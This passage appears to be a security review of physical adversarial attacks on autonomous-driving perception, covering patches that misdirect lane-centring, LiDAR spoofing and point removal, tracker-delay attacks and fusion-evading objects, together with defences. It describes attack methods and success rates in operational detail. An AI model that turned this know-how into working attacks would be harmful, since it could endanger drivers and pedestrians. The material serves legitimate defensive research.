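Light can change how a sign appears without altering the sign. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. Another attack uses flickering LEDs to exploit the rolling shutter in many cameras, which records an image row by row. The LEDs flicker too fast for people to see, but their brightness changes from one row to another, which leaves stripes on the sign in the image. Retroreflective patches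 affect the image only when headlights shine on them at night.

Whether the vehicle then breaks a rule depends on its other information and on the situation. A stored map can supply the correct speed limit but not the current colour of a traffic light. A false limit of 80 km/h has no effect on a car stuck behind traffic moving at 30 km/h. Zhang and colleagues note that most demonstrations use stop signs, where the danger is obvious.

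Recent tests on production cars show that the recognition step remains vulnerable. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two commercial vehicles past patterns designed to register as signs, and the vehicles' displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Such systems can remember a sign by its location, so the researchers drove away and cleared the memory after each run to keep one success from affecting the next. They counted an attack as successful when the sign appeared on the display, so the tests don't show whether either car would have slowed down.

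### False lane lines and steering

Automated lane centring has few stages between the camera image and the steering. A network detects the lane lines in the front camera's image, a controller plans a path midway between them, and the car steers along that path. An error in the detected lines can affect the steering without first passing through an object tracker, and often no second sensor measures the painted lines.

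In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) attacked the lane centring in OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They used a road patch with a dirt-like pattern that left the real lane lines visible. They counted the attack as successful if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. This meant moving the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road.

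The error had to continue over many frames, because a single wrong frame would barely move the car. The software limited changes in steering to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame. At 72 kilometres per hour, this could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres between frames. Once the car starts to turn, its camera sees the patch from a different position, so the attack changes how the patch appears in later frames.

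Ordinary expectation over transformation treats these views as random. Sato and colleagues instead calculated the sequence in four steps:

1. They started with a recorded drive along the target road and converted each frame to a view from above, where they added the patch.
2. They ran the lane-centring software on the altered frame and used a model of the car's motion to calculate where the resulting steering would take it.
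3. They shifted and rotated the next frame to match the new position, then repeated the process for the rest of the drive.
4. They adjusted the patch to bend the planned path to one side in every frame.

The last step targets the path because the steering calculation isn't differentiable, so the optimiser can't directly compute how changing each pixel would affect the steering angle.

The researchers tested 80 scenarios, trying to steer the car to the left and to the right in each of 40 recorded clips. Depending on how visible the pattern was, 97.5–100% of the attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. Modelling the car's reaction made a large difference. In a separate comparison using the longest patch, their method succeeded in every scenario, while a version using ordinary expectation over transformation succeeded in half. With the shortest patch, the rates were 66% and zero.

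The attack also worked better when the attacker knew which version of the lane-detection network to target. Patches designed for each of three versions succeeded at least 90% of the time, but patches transferred from one version to another succeeded 63% of the time on average.

Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. They placed a printed 1:12 model of the road and patch in front of the real OpenPilot camera. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the attack caused a collision from all 18 starting positions in both a highway and a local-road scenario.

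The researchers also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 45 kilometres per hour past cardboard boxes beside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none without it. Its lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw automatic emergency braking activate. But in these trials they inserted the error at the output of the lane-detection network, without a patch on the road. The experiments support each part of the path, but no single test showed a printed patch causing a real car to leave its lane.

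Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a closed-loop simulation. They inserted a false road curvature at the network's output, using error sizes from earlier patch experiments. Safety mechanisms and simulated drivers prevented some accidents. Sideways errors were especially hard to correct in time, though very alert drivers did notably better. Because the researchers inserted the errors directly, the results show what happens after a patch has misled the network, not how often that would happen.

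Some newer vehicles use camera images to build a map of the lanes as they drive, which gives attackers another way to change how the road appears to the vehicle. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a flashlight or a patch beside a real road made the map show the road as straight or turning too early.

### Wrong distance to the car ahead

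The relation between size and distance also works with an object's height. If an object of height *H* covers *h* pixels in an image with focal length *f*, its distance is

*Z* = *fH*/*h*.

*SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of patches that can switch between attack goals, uses this formula to calculate the true distance when measuring depth errors. With *f* = 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 metres high, a box 50 pixels high means the car is 30 metres away. If an attack shrinks the box to 40 pixels, the estimate rises to 37.5 metres.

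Suppose cruise control is set to keep a gap of 30 metres while the attack still shrinks the box by a fifth. The vehicle closes in until the reported box is 50 pixels high, the height that corresponds to 30 metres. The car's true image is then 62.5 pixels high, so the real gap is only 24 metres. At 20 metres per second, the time between the cars falls from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds. This reduces the safety margin but doesn't cause a collision by itself.

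For small errors, each pixel changes the distance estimate by about *Z*²/(*fH*), so the same pixel error has a larger effect on distant objects: 0.6 metres at a distance of 30 metres and 2.4 metres at 60. The effect on braking also depends on how the error changes over time. Emergency braking often uses the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the software calculates both from the same boxes, a constant 25% overestimate of distance also raises the speed estimate by 25%, so the time to collision stays the same. A constant 7.5-metre overestimate leaves the speed estimate unchanged, so at a closing speed of 10 metres per second it makes the collision seem 0.75 seconds further away.

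Physical attacks have produced errors of this size. According to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), Cheng and colleagues caused average depth errors above 6 metres in real driving video by attaching printed patches to a vehicle. Zheng and colleagues later caused errors above 10 metres with textures covering the vehicle's surface. Such patterns can affect any passing camera, whereas the 2026 paper's scratched-lens attack affects only the altered camera.

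*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) traced the error as far as the accelerator. Its attack altered OpenPilot's camera frames in software during simulated drives, at moments when a false distance would be most dangerous. It succeeded in all four high-risk scenarios, but only when the simulation included no safety interventions. In their 2025 tests, Chen and colleagues added emergency braking and a simulated driver. They found that emergency braking needed a sensor independent of the manipulated camera. Even without an attack, OpenPilot often braked hard only when it was already very close to the car ahead.

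Attacks can also fool systems with two cameras. Stereo systems infer distance from how far an object shifts between two images, so they must match the same point in both. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a surface texture that disrupts this matching and makes an object's estimated depth blend into the background's. In a full perception system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) addresses black-box attacks on stereo systems. These attacks depend on how well a patch developed on a substitute network works on the target network.

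### Slow processing and late reactions

An attack can also delay a camera system by making it track many false objects, without aiming for any particular one. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploited the fact that trackers keep an object for a while after it stops being detected, in case something has briefly hidden it. The altered images produced false detections in new places, so the tracker created more and more tracks. The detections then reappeared in the old places just in time to stop the tracker from deleting the tracks there.

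If the detector returns at most *N* boxes and the tracker keeps a lost object for *R* frames, the tracker may hold up to *RN* tracks. It compares each track with each new box, which takes up to *RN*² comparisons per frame. With *N* = 100 and *R* = 30, the maximum is 300,000, compared with 400 for a scene with 20 tracks and 20 boxes.

On one common combination of detector and tracker, the attack raised processing time from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 15 metres in that time. An earlier attack aimed only at the detector reached 411 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues also added the measured delays to the driving system Baidu Apollo in simulation. With their attack, 95% of runs ended in a crash, compared with about 30% for the earlier attacks and none without an attack. They tested only two scenarios, with ten runs for each combination of scenario, attack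 and tracker.

The crash rate applies to vehicles already affected by the delay. Ma and colleagues mainly altered stored images and did not establish whether the attack would work on a road. *SlowPerception* (2024) reported an average delay of 2.5 seconds in the physical world, although lighting, background and camera angle limited the effect. Zhang and colleagues report that the projector-based version needs a dark environment. The delay is also less dangerous on an empty road than when another car is crossing ahead.

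### Robust training and input filters

Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed images to a network's training data, together with the correct answers. In its basic form, developers look for the network settings *θ* that minimise the loss under the worst disturbance *δ* in an allowed set *S*:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*,*y*)</sub>[max<sub>*δ*∈*S*</sub> *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)].

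Here *x* is an image, *y* is the correct answer, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the network, and *L* measures its error. The protection depends on which changes *S* includes. For example, training against faint changes to pixels may not prepare a network for a large pattern on the road. Zhang and colleagues find that robust training can make output errors smaller, less precise and less continuous, but many methods offer no guarantee and attackers can adapt to them.

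Input filters are meant to remove the disturbance before the image reaches the network. Sato and colleagues tested five: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, median blurring, and a network that reconstructs the image. Strong settings stopped many attacks but also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that left normal driving unaffected, 99–100% of the attacks still succeeded. They suggest that these filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, while their road patch was visible. They did not test defences that require retraining the network.

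Stricter detection thresholds were not enough to prevent delays either. When Ma and colleagues raised the confidence score required for a box from 0.2 to 0.4, the attack still increased the number of tracks about 68-fold, compared with about 92-fold before. They warn that such adjustments usually make normal detection considerably worse.

Other defences check the result instead of cleaning the image. *RACF* (2026) describes a system on a small test car that uses the nearest cluster of LiDAR points to correct the camera's distance estimates. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, basic safety mechanisms and human intervention prevented accidents more effectively than a machine-learning defence.

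## How does a manipulated point cloud lead to a wrong driving action?

False LiDAR points can form a phantom object that makes a vehicle brake, and missing points can hide a real object until the vehicle hits it. A physical object with an unusual shape or a mirror-like surface can have either effect. False data can also shift an existing 3D box into or out of the vehicle's lane. Zhang and colleagues also list a delay attack, in which spoofing slows the LiDAR detector, much as false boxes slow a camera's tracker.

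### Errors that are already in metres

A LiDAR detector outputs bounding boxes directly in metres, so a position error doesn't grow with distance as a pixel error does. If an attack moves a box half a metre to the left, the planner receives the object with that same half-metre error, whether it is 10 or 50 metres away. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so moving its box one metre sideways puts the box's edge in the next lane.

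An attacker with a laser mainly controls the distance of a false point. The point appears in whatever direction the sensor is facing when the pulse arrives, and each 10 nanoseconds of delay moves it 1.5 metres outwards along the beam. The attacker's timing therefore determines how precisely a phantom can be placed. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested an older LiDAR with a predictable firing pattern and measured errors of about 10 centimetres for points within a frame and 35 centimetres for the whole pattern from one frame to the next.

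### Injected points and sudden braking

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, were the first to trace this kind of attack into a driving system. They chose Baidu Apollo, which at the time processed a point cloud in four steps:

1. It used a map to discard points outside the road.
2. It sorted the rest into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarised each cell by features such as the number of points and their maximum height.
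3. A neural network estimated the probability that each cell belonged to an obstacle.
4. The software grouped cells with a probability above 0.5 into objects, built a box around each one and passed the boxes to the tracker.

The researchers could inject about 100 false points into the sensor's data, about 60 of them reliably, across a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They tried existing patterns, 100 different directions and 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. They then searched for arrangements of the 60 points that raised the network's obstacle probability. About 75% of these attempts produced a phantom obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car, and the network classified every one as a vehicle.

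The grid helped the attack because it keeps only a summary of the heights in each cell. As a result, the software added harmless reflections from the road surface to the phantom. One phantom made from 20 false points ended up with 283 points in its box. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground points before the network processes the data.

They also ran Apollo's planner. When a phantom appeared in front of the moving car, Apollo decided to stop, and the car's speed fell from 43 km/h to zero within one second. That requires decelerating at about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can normally deliver. The simulator had no physics engine and moved the car exactly as planned, so the result shows that Apollo made a dangerous decision, but not how quickly a real car would stop. In a second scenario, a phantom kept a car waiting at a traffic light after the light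 had turned green. This attack should be easier on a real road because the target car is stationary.

In both scenarios, the phantom was so close that the planner had few options. By default, Apollo could steer around a stationary obstacle only if it had at least 15 metres to do so. The evidence is also limited because the researchers recorded the false points indoors, added them to stored data from a real drive, and assumed full knowledge of the network.

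### Why close phantoms are hard to create

A real object returns many more points when it is close. If a LiDAR's beams are Δ*θ* apart horizontally and Δ*φ* apart vertically, in radians, a surface of width *W* and height *H* at distance *Z* returns about

*N* = *WH*/(*Z*²Δ*θ*Δ*φ*)

points. Halving the distance quadruples the number. The table applies this to the rear of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and a LiDAR with a resolution of 0.2 by 0.4 degrees. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would stop a vehicle travelling at 43 km/h within the distance, ignoring any reaction time.

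| Distance | Points from a real car | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | About 70 | 1.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | About 280 | 3.6 m/s² |
| 10 m | About 1,100 | 7.1 m/s² |
| 5 m | About 4,400 | 14.3 m/s² |

The phantoms that force immediate braking are the hardest to create, because a phantom close to the vehicle needs more points to look complete. With 60 points, an attacker could fully imitate this car only at about 43 metres or more. At that distance, the vehicle can respond gently and has time to check the LiDAR against its other sensors. The 8-degree window also limits close phantoms, since it covers the car's full width only at about 13 metres or more.

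Better equipment has since reduced this obstacle. In 2023, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees on the older LiDAR. They estimated that faking a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker would no longer need to exploit a weakness in the network.

Spoofing is harder still when the vehicle is moving. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) projected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall averaged 1,016 points when it was 20 to 30 metres away but only 410 within the last 10 metres, whereas a real wall would have returned more points as the car approached. But 20 metres is roughly the braking distance at that speed, so the false wall was densest when a vehicle would have had to brake hard.

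Detectors also differ in how many points they need. In the 2023 tests, networks trained on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps them find partly hidden vehicles, but it also makes phantoms easier to create.

### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs have two features that manufacturers added to stop sensors from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires each pulse. The sensor uses the actual firing time, so it still measures correctly, but an attacker can't predict that time, so false points scatter along the beams. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends a recognisable signal, such as two pulses with a certain gap, and rejects returns that don't match.

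Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, six of them newer models. They measured point injection on seven but could place a chosen pattern of false points on only one, the older model that almost all previous studies had used. Another older LiDAR fired two pulses at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of spoofing against localisation, describes randomised pulses as an effective defence against injected points.

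The researchers then simulated the measured errors on five detection networks, with phantoms 0 to 14 metres ahead. Without randomisation, 80–100% of the attacks produced a detection in the intended area, and randomisation lowered the average for each network to 16–34%. Training data also made a large difference. One type of network had an average attack success rate of 10% when trained on Apollo's data, but 90% on Lyft and 100% on nuScenes. Fingerprinting alone helped little against phantoms, because about 100 false points still passed the check by chance, and with that many points the success rate was only about 3% lower.

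### Removed points and collisions

A removal attack must keep an object hidden until the vehicle can no longer stop, whereas a phantom may cause braking after a few frames. Zhang and colleagues therefore require high continuity and a close object for removal attacks, as well as a system in which LiDAR dominates sensor fusion.

One method exploits a filter in most LiDARs that discards points below a minimum distance, where measurements are unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) introduced this attack, which sends false returns before the real echoes arrive, so that the points appear too close and the filter deletes them. In a system like Autoware, this could also defeat the second channel that sends obstacle points straight to the planner, because the deleted points never reach that channel. The attacker must predict the sensor's timing, so randomisation and fingerprinting block the attack.

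Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found an attack that doesn't need this prediction. It floods the sensor with so many pulses that a false return accompanies nearly every measurement, which moves the real object's points to random distances. In one outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than ten seconds.

They then simulated the effect in Apollo, with a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a collision, by the distance between the two when the attack began.

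| LiDAR | 10 m | 15 m | 16 m | 17 m | 18–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 16 channels | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Older, 32 channels | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Newer, timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Newer, pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began at 10 metres was almost always too late, probably because the car had already braked. Timing randomisation gave no protection when the attack began at 17 metres or more. With fingerprinting, the attack still fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases but never caused a crash. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues think too few points disappeared to mislead the tracker.

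The 2025 study weakened the case for fingerprinting. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues concentrated the false pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scanned the target, which produced more chance matches with the fingerprint. On two fingerprinted LiDARs, the attack removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, and Apollo's detector missed a real car in 98% of frames.

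They also tested both removal methods from the roadside on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, trying to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Against a newer LiDAR without fingerprinting, the original method hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres.

At 60 km/h, the adaptive method succeeded against a fingerprinted LiDAR in every frame beyond 40 metres and in half of the frames between 20 and 30 metres. But at 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of an effect at long range, but little evidence of one at the distance where braking becomes urgent.

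A human drove the car in these high-speed tests. To test whether the attacks would change how a vehicle drove itself, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an earlier version of Autoware, with an older 32-channel LiDAR. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

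These tests show the complete path from laser to motion on a real vehicle, although only at low speed. They also show that the attacks don't depend on neural networks, because this vehicle found obstacles by grouping nearby points. No test combined high speed, automated driving and a fingerprinted LiDAR.

### Objects that mislead LiDAR

Physical objects can cause similar errors. An attacker doesn't have to aim them at a moving sensor, and their effect can last as long as they remain in view. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an experiment in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the whole car from LiDAR detection, with a success rate of 80%. According to *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), such objects are shaped and sized to lower the detector's confidence score. Most of the car's points remain, so a system that also sends unclassified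 obstacle points to the planner might still brake.

Reflective surfaces can cause errors in the LiDAR measurement itself. A tilted mirror may deflect a pulse so that no echo returns, which leaves a gap in the point cloud. It may also deflect the pulse onto another surface, and the echo then returns by the same route. The LiDAR does not detect the change in direction, so it places the point in the direction it sent the pulse, at a distance equal to the pulse's full outward path. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the pulse then travels 6 metres to a wall, a point appears 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

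*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to add phantom obstacles and hide real ones. It reports that the attacks disrupted Autoware's object detection, put errors into its map of occupied space and triggered hazardous driving. The researchers tested different arrangements safely in a driving simulator, using models based on their measurements. Randomisation and fingerprinting offer no obvious protection because the misleading echoes come from the LiDAR's own pulses.

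### Boxes shifted in shared data

Some connected vehicles will share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. An attacker in this network can falsify the shared data without interfering with any vehicle's LiDAR. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies systems in which vehicles exchange feature maps, the intermediate output of a detection network. The attacker takes part with a valid identity, so checking who sent the data doesn't stop the attack.

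This attack is hard to detect because it moves an existing car's box by at most half a metre per frame instead of adding or removing a car. If a box 1.8 metres wide shifts sideways by 0.5 metres, the old and new boxes still share 57% of their combined area, so a system that matches overlapping boxes may treat them as the same car. The shift can have a larger effect once the software estimates motion. If the shift grows from zero to 0.5 metres in half a second, the car seems to move sideways at 1 metre per second, and a two-second forecast would move it 2 metres sideways.

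Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the attack in closed-loop simulation:

- **False lane entry:** The attack shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. In 9 of 12 cases, the victim braked on a clear road. On average, the attack reduced its speed by 52% within a second.
- **False lane exit:** The attack shifted a stopped car that slightly blocked the victim's lane out of that lane. In 4 of 10 cases, the victim braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5 seconds. In the worst case, it was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

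These closed-loop results are better evidence of a system-level effect than a replay of recorded data would be, but they cover only 22 cases. The attacker also knew the perception network, though not the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software.

Tests on recorded scenarios suggest that the simulations may overstate the danger. A case counted as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres. This happened in 19–50% of cases on a simulated dataset, depending on the network and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7–11% on data from real vehicles.

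Zhang, Zhang and Mao also built a detector, PoseGuard, which picks out objects that could affect the planned path and compares the shared result with the vehicle's own detection. If the two disagree, it looks for unusual differences between the vehicles' feature maps around that object. Checks on the whole map tend to miss the attack because it changes only a tiny part of the map.

PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. On the recorded scenarios, it caught 58–84% of attacks in the simulated dataset and 49–53% in the real one, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Existing defences caught no more than about 13%. The false-alarm rate could be a problem for a system that processes ten or more frames a second, although the earlier steps should leave fewer objects to check.

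### Checks on laser signals and occlusion

More complex fingerprints would make chance matches rarer, but they would also shorten the LiDAR's range. Eye-safety limits cap the total laser power, so if a LiDAR splits each measurement into *N* pulses, each pulse can have only 1/*N* of the power. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that this reduces the range to about 1/√*N* of its original value, so four pulses would cut a range of 200 metres to about 100. They recommend timing randomisation as the first step because it has little effect on range or eye safety.

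Newer designs try to recognise or recover the LiDAR's own echoes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip that marks its pulses in two ways, with random settings for each shot, to protect the measurement even if the attacker knows the design. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses a neural network to reconstruct the scene during an attack from the full record of light received over time, which an ordinary point cloud no longer contains.

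Other checks rely on occlusion. A real car blocks the laser, so the sensor should receive no echoes from the road directly behind it. In the example above, a complete car at 5 metres would intercept about 4,400 beams. If an attacker places only 60 false points there, more than 4,300 beams pass through the supposed car and may return points from behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced defences based on this kind of inconsistency, and a later system, Shadow-Catcher, examines the shadows behind detected objects.

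These checks rely on an attacker being unable to inject enough points to imitate a whole object. This did not hold for the older LiDAR in the 2023 tests, where the attacker could cover an entire car with injected points and leave a realistic shadow. It may still hold for newer sensors that prevent attackers from injecting points in precise patterns. Researchers can test such defences on longer sequences with *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of more than 460,000 point clouds with simulated injection and removal attacks.

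Flooding attacks instead leave scattered points, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect to be easy to recognise as a pattern. But according to the 2026 reconstruction study, the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. Both could be right, since software may detect that a region is abnormal without being able to identify the real points in it. It could then warn the vehicle but not restore the missing pedestrian. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down in this situation. That would reduce the risk of a collision, but an attacker who only wants to obstruct traffic would still partly succeed.

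## Does combining cameras and LiDAR stop the error?

Combining cameras and LiDAR stops many errors that affect only one of them. If a laser removes a car from the LiDAR point cloud, the camera still records the car, and if the laser adds a phantom object, the camera image still shows an empty road. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this protection assumes at least one sensor is right. An attacker can defeat it by deceiving both sensors at once, or by feeding one sensor false data that the other cannot check. The outcome also depends heavily on what the software does when the sensors disagree.

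### How fusion settles a disagreement

Late fusion pairs LiDAR boxes with overlapping camera boxes, but some boxes have no match. To handle these, designers can require both sensors to detect an object or accept a detection from either.

Accepting a detection from either sensor protects against missed objects, and requiring both to agree protects against phantoms, but neither rule protects against both errors. Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR miss a car in 90% of frames, while the camera independently misses it in 5%. The combined system misses the car in only 4.5% of frames if either sensor's detection is enough, but in 90.5% if both must agree. Now suppose the LiDAR reports a phantom in 80% of frames, and the camera independently reports something in the same place in 1%. The system accepts the phantom in about 80% of frames if either detection is enough, but in only 0.8% if both must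 agree.

According to Cao, Wang and colleagues, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI both used hard-coded rules to match detections and decide which sensor takes priority. Developers can inspect such rules, add safety measures to them and replace one detector without retraining the other.

Some systems instead process the camera and LiDAR data in sequence. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this cascaded fusion in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. In the two examples they tested, a camera detector finds objects in the image, and a second network then searches for each one among the LiDAR points in that direction. Because the second network searches only where the camera detector found something, it ignores a LiDAR phantom in an empty part of the image, but it also misses any car the camera detector missed, even if the car's LiDAR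 points are intact.

Early fusion joins the data before any detection takes place. Khan and colleagues write the joined features as

*F* = [φ<sub>img</sub>(*I*); φ<sub>pc</sub>(*T* · *PC*)],

where *I* is the image, *PC* is the point cloud, and *T* is the calibration matrix that converts LiDAR coordinates into camera coordinates. The two functions φ extract features, and the semicolon places the results side by side. Many networks join the sensors somewhat later, after several layers of separate processing, which Hallyburton and colleagues call feature-level fusion.

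Here training, not a written rule, determines how much each sensor counts when they disagree. As a very simplified example, suppose a network calculates its score as 0.7 times the LiDAR evidence plus 0.3 times the camera evidence, and reports an object above 0.5. A phantom with LiDAR evidence of 0.9 and no camera evidence scores 0.63, so the network reports it. A real car with camera evidence of 0.9 and no LiDAR points scores 0.27, so the network misses it. Zhang and colleagues label this condition "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion" in their graphs.

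| Design | A LiDAR phantom survives if | A real object disappears if |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, both sensors must agree | The camera reports an object in the same place | Either sensor misses it |
| Late fusion, either sensor is enough | The LiDAR detector reports it | Both sensors miss it |
| Cascaded fusion, camera first | It lies in the direction of a camera detection | The camera misses it, or the LiDAR network doesn't find it there |
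| Early or feature-level fusion | The LiDAR features alone raise the score enough | The remaining features leave the score too low |

### A phantom on an empty road

Hallyburton and colleagues tested how well camera-LiDAR fusion blocks an attack on the LiDAR alone. They added 10 to 200 false points to recorded LiDAR data, copying the patterns of partly hidden cars, and ran four fusion networks on the altered data. Three of them, two cascaded and one feature-level, generally detected the fake car in less than 5% of cases without any special defence. The fourth, a feature-level network called EPNET, was much more vulnerable. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack, which the researchers think explains its vulnerability.

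This is good evidence that fusion protects against attackers, but only those who can inject at most 200 points. Later equipment has injected more than 6,000 points into an older LiDAR. A network that combines data from both sensors might classify a phantom that dense as a real object, although a cascaded system would still need a camera detection in the same direction.

### False points in line with a real car

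The same researchers then moved the false points to places where the camera had already detected a car. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region formed by extending a rectangle in the image into the distance.

The attack works because an image contains directions but no distances. In the simplest camera model, a point *X* metres to the side, *Y* metres up or down and *Z* metres ahead appears at the image position

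(*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*),

where *f* is again the focal length. If an attacker multiplies all three coordinates by the same number *s*, the position becomes

(*f* · *sX*/*sZ*, *f* · *sY*/*sZ*) = (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*),

which is where it was before. With *f* = 1,000, a point at (1, 0.5, 25) appears at (40, 20), and so does a point at (1.28, 0.64, 32). The camera can't contradict a false distance along this ray. In practice the match is approximate, since the LiDAR and the camera sit in slightly different places on the vehicle.

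A car looks smaller when it is farther away, so late fusion might detect that the camera and LiDAR boxes no longer match, but the overlap test is fairly tolerant. A car 1.8 metres wide covers 72 pixels at 25 metres and 56 at 32 metres. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the intersection over union is (25/32)², or 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker could move the LiDAR box of a car at 25 metres back to about 35 metres or forward to about 18 metres before the software stopped pairing it with the camera's box.

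The attacker in this study knows nothing about the perception software and does not interfere with the camera, but must know roughly where the target car is. The false points must also come from a suitable direction. This is easiest when the spoofer, the target and the victim are lined up, as vehicles in a lane often are.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million cases with the four fusion networks and three LiDAR-only networks. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and placed them from 10 metres in front of a real car to 30 metres behind it. In one case, 20 points about 7 metres behind a car made a cascaded network report the car there, although the real car had 238 points. The researchers call this a translation because it both removes the object from its true position and creates it elsewhere.

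Nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away was vulnerable to a phantom on all seven networks. At 35 metres, the attack could also make about half of the cars disappear on every network except EPNET. These figures count a car as vulnerable if at least one combination of distance and number of points worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. A compact random cluster of points worked about as well as the copied outline of a car.

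Occlusion checks helped little. The 2020 check for laser beams that pass through an object mostly fails here, because a real car in front of the false points already blocks most of those beams. More than 99% of the successful attacks on the four fusion networks still worked. Shadow-Catcher stopped between 9% and 42% of them, depending on the network, but in the researchers' reconstruction it also rejected most real objects.

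The 2020 check gave attackers a new way to hide a car. If an attacker places false points behind a real car, beams appear to have passed through the car, and the check rejects it. With 200 points, this worked on at least 40% of cars 50 metres away.

To study the effect on driving, Hallyburton and colleagues recorded camera and LiDAR data in a simulator, added false points in front of a real car, and ran Apollo on the altered data. Apollo's camera software detected the real car throughout, but Apollo still accepted the false points as a new object nearby and braked hard. The researchers then replayed its commands in the simulator, so the test was not closed-loop.

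They also showed with real equipment that a spoofer behind a parked car could move a cluster of false points towards and away from that car. The spoofer and the victim were both stationary, and the sensor was an older 16-channel LiDAR. The later laser attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h, described above, showed that a spoofer can aim at a moving vehicle, but those attacks did not have to keep false points in line with another car.

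### One object that deceives both sensors

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR. A laser pattern designed for a LiDAR may not fool a camera. Cao, Wang and colleagues altered the object's shape to disturb both sensors at once. Dents and bulges change the shading and outline in the camera image as well as the positions of the LiDAR points.

The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to both sensors from different positions. One detector processed the simulated image and another processed the point cloud. An optimiser then adjusted the object's shape to lower the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores. If both scores fall far enough, neither detector reports the object, so no late-fusion rule can recover it.

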